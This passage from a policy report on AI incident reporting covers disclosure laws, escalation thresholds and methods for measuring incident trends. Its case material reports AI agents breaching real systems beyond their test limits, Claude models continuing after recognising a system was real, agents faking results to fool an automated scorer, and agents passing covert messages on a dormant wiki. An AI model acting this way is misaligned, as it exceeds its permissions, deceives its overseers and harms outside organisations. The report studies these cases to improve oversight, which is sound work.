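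The delay mattered most to people outside OpenAI. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, OpenAI did not warn the portal's operators to look for a weakness or preserve their logs. By contrast, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it found Hugging Face's credentials.

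Anthropic has published its own cases. According to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told in the test instructions that it had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In some runs, a model continued after recognising that the system was probably real. Anthropic later asked METR to investigate independently.

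Unlike most incident reports, that review gives the number of runs searched. It found six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The failure was therefore rare in those tests, although the figure counts only the cases that Anthropic's search could find. OpenAI's total of 19 is harder to interpret on its own, because it could rise just from staff searching more of the company's old logs.

A later account is much less specific. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups its examples into four categories:

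- using a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details because the organisations had asked it to and because publication could expose weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

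News reports supplied some details about the category on forms. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice versions of websites failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that one application dated from May and 19 from August, and that officials had not processed any of them when the problem was discovered.

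The dates are more useful to an engineer than the total. They suggest that either nobody noticed the application in May or nobody fixed its cause, and the same thing happened 19 more times. Other developers can also learn from the failed practice sites to test whether an agent stops when its practice site is missing or looks for the real one.

Anthropic has good reasons for leaving out names, and another company can still learn from its categories what kinds of behaviour to look for. The categories don't help much in finding the cause. Anthropic also rated the impact as "minimal" itself. EconoTimes reports that tests had sent a fabricated homicide report to authorities in Philadelphia, and a police officer who had to follow it up might rate the impact differently.

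Both companies decided for themselves which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail. The US government has started to object to this. After the visa applications came to light, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorized behaviour by their agents immediately and, according to Cross, called the requirement "not optional".

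## Legal duties to report, and a test of whether their thresholds work

Whether a company must disclose an incident depends on where it operates, what kind of AI it makes and what harm followed. The European Union and several American states have laws that require some reports. But some of these duties have hardly begun to apply, and others have thresholds so high that it was unclear whether even the Hugging Face incident met them.

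### Who must report what, and since when

The EU's AI Act requires incident reports under two articles. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring, policing or medical care, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

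| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers (developers) of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California |
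| To whom | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
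| Status in December 2026 | Applies since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to start in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets an outer limit of 15 days, but a provider has to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The limit on alterations addresses Turri's worry that a developer might retrain a system the morning after a failure. Deployers have to tell the provider immediately, which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

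A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms, as DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes the Act:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is more useful for fairness than the American ones because it includes breaches of fundamental rights, which do not require an injury. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the draft guidance lists discriminatory selection and refused loans as examples of indirect harm.

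The fictional hospital tool TriageAid would probably count as a medical device. If so, its developer would report the case of the patient in intensive care under the EU's rules for devices, and would report only the unequal treatment of patients who needed an interpreter under Article 73. The authority would have to pass that second report on to the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which are better placed to judge it than a product inspector.

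None of this would happen today, because the EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay is limited to Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it keeps the Act's general start date, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 seems to have almost nothing to apply to.

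The amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers high-risk systems already on the market at those dates only if their designs later change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without its developer having to report under Article 73.

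The delay did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. The Commission can now fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no equivalent federal law, though Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could create one. The White House has acted without such a law. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure in October and soon afterwards asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for AI companies to alert federal officials. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The alert process was still being designed.

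Information Age reported in November that Australia's government was planning an AI crackdown after the Medicare breach. The plan did not yet oblige any company to report incidents.

### The Hugging Face incident under these laws

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests that definition on the Hugging Face incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The lowest threshold is bodily injury, and the highest is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The agents injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth category could apply.

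That category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider each condition in turn:

- Deception is arguable. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
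- The condition about tests is arguably met, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because a break-in with no injuries is a long way from the mass harm the laws describe.

In August, Wijk and colleagues published evidence that some agents had faked results, apparently to fool the automated scorer. This strengthens the case that the deception condition was met, but does much less for the condition about catastrophic risk. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

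The officials' reading is defensible, but the definition requires a company to know whether its agents were deceptive and dangerous before it can tell whether it must report. Outside investigators took weeks to find this out. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce such information, so a law should not require it in advance. Even if the incident had met the threshold, the report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary.

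OpenAI did notify the EU. It is less clear whether it had to, and the answer depends on two questions.

One question is whether the break-in was a serious incident. It killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so the duty to report would apply only if it seriously harmed property or breached rights, such as the protection of personal data. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is more specific. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the five days began on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files, they would have ended on 25 July.

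The other question is whether Article 55 covers an unreleased model. TNW points out that the duties begin once a provider places a model on the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research prototype. However, about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the whole incident was outside the law.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The second point is more worrying, because a company could run its next test entirely on unreleased models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that other legal experts also doubt how far the EU's powers reach when an agent escapes from a test. OpenAI's filing does not prove that the law required a report, because a cautious company might file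 one anyway. In November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Another OpenAI case has an even weaker link to the listed harms. For two months, its agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

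### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out more systematically which incidents a threshold would catch. They built their own framework from existing AI laws and older rules in health, finance and other fields, and applied that to ten incidents instead of the EU or California rules. They then used what they learned to criticise the existing AI laws.

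Their framework decides whether an incident needs an international response. The possible results are "escalate" (countries should coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) and "discard". An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this area, as they often do for military uses? |
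| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did somebody steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that they should count together? |
| 5. Harm | Did a recognised kind of harm occur, and was it at least "severe", level 4 of 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to work together? |
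| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a failure that threatens other systems or countries? |

A "yes" to the third question escalates an incident before anyone has confirmed harm. This is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Without a "yes", an incident generally has to be severe and spread across borders to escalate.

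| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met the criterion for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised deepfakes of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Little actual harm, but a serious near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
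| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign below the threshold for escalation |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause the attack |
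| Russian military intelligence funded a group of AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate | A linked pattern that crossed borders and did lasting damage |
| A network of websites fed Russian disinformation into chatbots' training data | Escalate | A linked pattern that crossed borders and did lasting damage |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage. Its rules required it to discard three incidents, so these results are not errors in the ordinary sense, but two of them show what a causation test can miss. The framework discards a case if investigators do not yet know whether a chatbot helped someone make a poison, even though that uncertainty is a good reason to investigate further. In the school shooting, the failure to learn from was allegedly a company's decision not to pass on a warning. OpenAI's staff made a similar decision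 when they let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

The deepfakes were also difficult to assess because Grok users produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and an assessor who looked at each image separately would have rated none of them severe enough. Grouping the images under the fourth criterion solved this. But Gomez and colleagues also report that, under the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding these up. The two escalations therefore seem to depend on the assessors' judgement more than the table suggests.

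From the test and the text of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults that lead authorities to miss incidents.

A developer can detect that somebody has copied its model's weights, but not what the thief does with them. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only after it has caused harm such as an injury, when it may be too late to prevent more.

SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining related ones. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, requires them to combine technical incidents that share a root cause.

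A reporting threshold can fail because developers cannot apply it or because they seldom reach it. Article 73 covers "serious harm" to health but gives developers no measure of how serious the harm must be. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they would exclude a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA's thresholds are lower and still measurable, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a disruption longer than 24 hours.

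Reporting thresholds are hard to set for what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, which are harms that continue at a low level across a large population without a clear start. In 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm would permanently trigger a rule that requires a report whenever it exists, but would never trigger a rule that requires a distinct event.

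For standing conditions, they suggest that companies report abnormal changes instead, as banks do when fraud losses exceed an agreed limit. For example, a chatbot company that normally found signs of crisis in seven of every 10,000 users might have to report a rise to ten. This seems sensible for sudden deterioration, but it would treat existing harm as normal. A hiring tool that had always marked down older applicants would show no change to report. Fairness problems would also need a fixed limit, such as a maximum gap between groups.

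Better thresholds would not be enough by themselves. Gomez and colleagues describe thresholds as the top of three layers. The bottom layer is data, meaning what somebody can detect, and the middle layer is definitions, such as agreed categories of harm and a scale of severity. A gap in either lower layer makes the thresholds unworkable. For example, OpenAI measures signs of mental health crises, while Anthropic has studied how often conversations might "disempower" users. These measures overlap but don't match, so a regulator could not set one threshold for both companies. Neither company publishes a continuous series of figures.

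They would also adjust an incident's severity rating for vulnerable users, since a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. Many companies already estimate users' ages or look for signs of crisis, but they do not use this information to rate incidents.

This work is useful for showing how thresholds go wrong, but the test is small. The researchers designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, with no independent list of right answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. A "discard" means only that an incident needs no international response, and the threshold for that is higher than for a report to one regulator. Still, the Hugging Face incident, which was not among the ten, suggests that the third criterion would improve on California's law. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, so the incident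 would probably have been escalated at once, without anyone first having to prove deception.

### Seven design choices

A threshold is only one part of a reporting system. Wei and Heim compared systems in nine American industries where safety is critical, from nuclear power to pesticides, and described their design in terms of seven dimensions. Article 73 and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) differ on nearly all of them:

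| Dimension | Options | Article 73 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Both | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees and governments | Providers to regulators | Aviation staff to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm | Includes hazards and near misses |
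| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | The authority knows the company | NASA removes identifying details |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | The provider investigates and the authority acts | NASA alerts organisations that can fix the problem |

A "situation" is a hazard that has been exposed to the outside world, such as a gap in Uber's map once a car was using the map to drive.

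The European Commission's notice announcing the draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025), lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73. Wei and Heim suggest that a government may need a separate system for each goal, because the threat of penalties discourages candid reports.

### Near misses and the burden of reporting

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for requiring reports of near misses and other events with little measurable harm. It led to detailed findings about why hundreds of agents joined an attack, but a reporting threshold of 50 casualties would have excluded it. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies have to report only mass harm, governments will learn little that they wouldn't hear anyway. No binding AI rule that Gomez and colleagues examined requires near-miss reports, although aviation investigators have long studied near misses.

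The main objection to a broad reporting duty is that regulators could receive too many reports. Wei and Heim cite estimates that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a regulator that received 100 reports of harm a year could also expect 30,000 reports of near misses. Staff might overlook the important ones, especially if many were product complaints. A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they would only have to report the ones they found.

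Vague wording makes both problems worse. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers told American investigators that certain problems were not safety defects, and how one manufacturer later recalled cars for those problems. Narrow wording can also fail. Some states exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report these thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

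The most sensible rule would require prompt reports for a short list of events that are dangerous even when they cause no harm, such as stolen weights or agents that escape from a test. Companies could summarise lesser near misses every few months. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports, and they would let companies combine and anonymise cases. They want regulators to have the power to revise the list, because an event that is surprising today may be well understood in two years.

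### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early, and have the least reason to disclose it. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes its failures can attract more scrutiny than one that says nothing. Mandates also produce reports; Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, an American database of problems with drugs and medical devices, come from manufacturers obeying legal requirements.

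But a legal duty cannot make a company report something it has not noticed. Outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had detected them. Mandates also tend to cover severe harm and lead to penalties, so companies may report only what is required. Voluntary systems can collect less serious events and accounts from employees, users and researchers. Their weakness is low participation. For example, few American railroads joined a scheme modelled on ASRS.

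Compulsory and voluntary reporting systems can fill gaps in each other's records. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers alongside its compulsory reports. In a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, one central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources.

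For AI, a hybrid system could require developers to report the most serious incidents and let anyone else report voluntarily. Dixon and Frase have proposed that governments, companies and non-profits all use one reporting standard, which would make it easier to match a user's complaint with the developer's account of the same event. Without one, separate systems might count the event twice and never connect the evidence.

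A hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems best, provided the voluntary part is not used to justify weak legal duties. The wiki case supports giving outsiders an open channel for reports. The Hugging Face case supports requiring developers to report, because only OpenAI had the logs that explained its agents' behaviour.

### Public or confidential reports

Companies want confidentiality partly because of the conflict with liability that McGregor describes. Latham & Watkins warn that companies could face civil claims from affected users as well as fines. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, mentions the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this would probably not stop claimants from using the facts in a report. Reports can also reveal trade secrets, personal data or unrepaired weaknesses.

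Employees, by contrast, may fear losing their jobs if an employer can identify them, and Wei and Heim note that such fears persist even in anonymous systems. Complete anonymity also makes an investigation harder because nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions. ASRS avoids much of this problem by letting NASA's analysts see who sent a report before they remove the name.

Making reports public lets many people outside government use them. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, sceptics and even competitors' employees asked useful questions about the Hugging Face incident within days. Other developers get no warning from a report that stays in a state office. Secrecy is especially harmful in discrimination cases, since victims often do not know that an AI system treated them differently. TriageAid's patients could not challenge the unequal ratings or claim compensation if the developer's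 report reached only a regulator.

One compromise is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. ASRS offers a limited form of this to individuals. For AI companies, a regulator could waive the fine for a late discovery or a minor breach in return for a full account, which would probably encourage candour. But if the protection also blocked victims' claims, companies could avoid paying for harm by reporting it first.

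Authorities could also keep full reports confidential and publish a shorter version with the cause, the affected groups and the fix. California already partly does this. SB 53 exempts filed reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state must publish anonymised summaries every year. An annual summary is too slow to warn other companies about an urgent danger, so officials would also need to send alerts, as NASA does. Some state laws make that harder by restricting what states may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. The EU's Act is more flexible and allows authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

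### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, GovAI made seven recommendations for American states and the EU. Most of them match a difficulty in the Hugging Face case:

1. **Include near misses.** Limited harm was one reason the incident was hard to fit into California's law.
2. **Include training, testing and internal use.** This would remove the doubt about whether a duty covers unreleased models.
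3. **Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.** OpenAI chose to invite outsiders, and it set limits on what they could examine.
4. **Make it easier to identify whose agent acted.** Hugging Face published its first notice before it knew where the attack came from.
5. **Specify which data developers must preserve.** Without the agents' transcripts, the outside investigators could not have studied their reasoning.
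6. **Try out safe harbours.** These would encourage companies to report early and candidly.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.** Otherwise, a report could lead to no change at all.

The third and fifth would close a gap that LaRoche describes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026). The state laws require a report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. The EU goes further on evidence. The AI Office can now order a company to retain data and documents for the AI systems it supervises directly, though that power does not cover every developer's test. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation either.

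Identifying agents may be the hardest of the seven to put into practice. A label that an agent attaches to its own messages would help with accidents, but an attacker could remove it, and perhaps an out-of-control agent could too. Records kept by the developer would be harder to tamper with, but Hugging Face would still have had to know which developer to ask.

### Systems beyond the largest developers

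Even if legislators adopted all seven, the law would still not require reports of many harmful incidents, because the state laws and Article 55 apply only to the most powerful models and their developers. The Replit database deletion would probably have triggered none of the four duties in the table. It injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, and software development is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses.

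A model's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do in a particular setting. A small model that ranks patients or job applicants can treat thousands of people unfairly, and the company that uses it often learns of the problem before the developer. Wei and Heim cite a European survey of people who had problems with consumer products. About 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer, and only 10% a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, a law that covers only large developers will miss many of the problems that users report to deployers.

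There are good reasons not to give a small software company the same reporting duties as OpenAI. The smaller company may have no safety staff or access to the model it uses, and thousands of poor reports would not help a regulator. A lighter duty could still work if it required deployers to send only a short notice when a system causes serious harm or treats groups unequally.

People who report an AI incident would also need to know where to send the report. In the United States, the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each one to the right agency. A similar office for AI could accept a hospital's report about a triage tool and a customer's report about a deleted database, and neither would have to work out which law applied.

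## From incident counts to rates and trends

A single office for AI incident reports would probably receive more each year, but that would not show that AI was becoming less safe. Public databases are already growing. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Atherton, who edits the database, told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise. People also used AI much more in 2025 than in 2022.

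### Counts, rates and exposure

The number of recorded incidents, N, is the product of three quantities:

N = p × r × E

Here p is the share of incidents that get recorded, r is the rate of incidents per unit of use, and E is exposure, or how much people use the system. Judging whether AI is becoming safer requires r, but a database gives only N, the number of recorded incidents.

In this invented example, recorded incidents double while the system becomes four times safer:

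| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents (N) | 40 | 80 |
| Share recorded (p) | 10% | 20% |
| True incidents (N ÷ p) | 400 | 400 |
| Uses (E) | 1 million | 4 million |
| True incidents per million uses (r) | 400 | 100 |

Knowing the exposure helps, but it isn't enough. An analyst who divided the records by the number of uses would get 40 per million in the first year and 20 in the second, and would see only part of the improvement. They could also get the direction wrong. If the recorded share had fallen to 2%, the same 80 records would represent 4,000 incidents, and the true rate would have risen from 400 to 1,000 per million.

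The share of incidents that gets recorded is hard to estimate because an incident has to pass several filters to enter a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and tell someone else. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 70% of incidents passed each of these six filters, about 12% would reach the database, compared with about 21% if 77% passed each one. Slightly better detection and reporting at every stage could therefore nearly double the count.

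### How the OECD's monitor gathers incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the larger of the two collections that researchers have used to study trends. Its software runs every day, and the OECD describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
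2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger model checks the rest.
3. The models repeat the check on the individual articles and drop an event if none of its articles describes an incident or hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels from three articles by different news outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

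The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become separate entries, so a lawsuit months after an accident can raise the count without any new harm. In the AI Incident Database, an editor would add the lawsuit to the existing record.

Duplicates can also appear on the same day. OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's home page, has two entries dated 1 December 2026 that seem to cover the same attack on Canadian government networks. One of them combines the attack with a test in which AI models broke into a simulated company network in Britain. Other entries from that day include a forecast that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit, both of which the monitor counts as hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the monitor in 2026, hazards made up 5,312 of its 14,530 entries, or more than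 a third.

By 5 December the OECD listed about 19,660 entries. That growth would be hard to interpret even without the duplicates, because the OECD replaced its older machine-learning method with language models in November 2024. It has been relabelling older entries with the new method, but until it finishes, a jump around that date could come from the change in method.

The OECD has written of an "exponential increase" in incidents, but it also notes on its monitor's home page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both statements can be true. The share corrects for some of the growth in media attention, but it isn't a rate of harm. If newspapers print more stories about AI investment, the share falls even when AI harms people as often as before. The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the coverage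 into 14 themes and tracks each one's share. A theme's share can shrink just because another theme gets more coverage.

### The SORT framework

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for estimating harm and exposure separately. It starts with a precise question, because a count of "chatbot incidents" might mean deaths, lawsuits or bad answers. The question has four parts, whose initials spell SORT:

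- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it in

In the main trial, the subject was conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity was a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event was the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The timeframe was a calendar year, and the researchers compared 2024 with 2025.

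Next, the researchers' search script collects matching records from an incident database, and its language model estimates how many instances of harm each one describes. The true number can't be lower than the total, since people have already recorded those harms. If many more records match only part of the question, the question may be too narrow.

The analyst then makes a best estimate of harm and of exposure in each period, using the strongest evidence available:

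1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports
2. a combination of partial sources
3. a range suggested by experts
4. no estimate at all, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

Finally, the analyst compares the two trends. If harm has grown more slowly than exposure, harm per use has fallen.

| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
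|---|---|---|
| **Exposure is rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure is falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

A question is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak or a trend is too close to flat. To judge this, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means the true figure has a 95% chance of lying between 2 and 8 million. A computer draws many random values from these ranges, classifies each draw and calculates the percentage that fall into each category.

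Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a source always captures 10% of incidents, its count doubles only when the actual number of incidents doubles. But the bias doesn't cancel when the recorded share changes, as in the invented example, and media attention to AI has varied over time.

### What the trial found

The databases were of little use for estimating how common harmful chatbot responses were. In the AI Incident Database, the model found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Its estimate of the instances they described rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two records that each summarised a large number of cases, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. In the OECD's monitor, the model found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories,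 one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimate from other sources. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models responded to such conversations in the way it wanted. The researchers applied these rates to their estimates of all weekly chatbot users in the United States, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

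| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The result was "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The label "mitigating" is slightly too reassuring, because the estimated number of harmful responses grew by 1.6 million.

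The estimated improvement also relies entirely on OpenAI's figures. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they put at 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. If other chatbots improved less, harm fell by less than estimated. This possibility matters most for companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers. OpenAI had also measured these shares on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The downward trend is more believable than the estimated counts, which are in the millions.

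The evidence on driverless cars is better, because the American road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. Reports of crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars' mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million over the same period. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and "mitigating" got a weight of 91%. The mileage figures are less reliable than the crash counts, since part of the 2025 figure comes from Waymo's announcements that it had passed 100 million and 200 million miles. A full assessment would also subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

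Three other questions proved unclassifiable:

- **Wrongful arrests after face recognition errors.** The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. State and local police carry out most of the searches, but nobody keeps a systematic count of them.
- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, when about 4,400 mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or consumer body, and nobody knows how many people saw a scam and ignored it.
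- **AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms.** No public source counts the failed attacks, so nobody can calculate what share succeed.

The method works poorly for the last two, which involve deliberate harm, because attackers don't report how often they try. It can also miss changes within a period. If a harm surged in March and disappeared by June, a comparison of two calendar years might show only a modest rise.

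### A method from public health

Early in 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a "study". In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the headline as a sign that people want such declarations and that somebody needs to make them carefully.

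Health agencies had a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. They couldn't count infections exactly, but they still had to decide when to act, so they sorted the situation into phases. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then.
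3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
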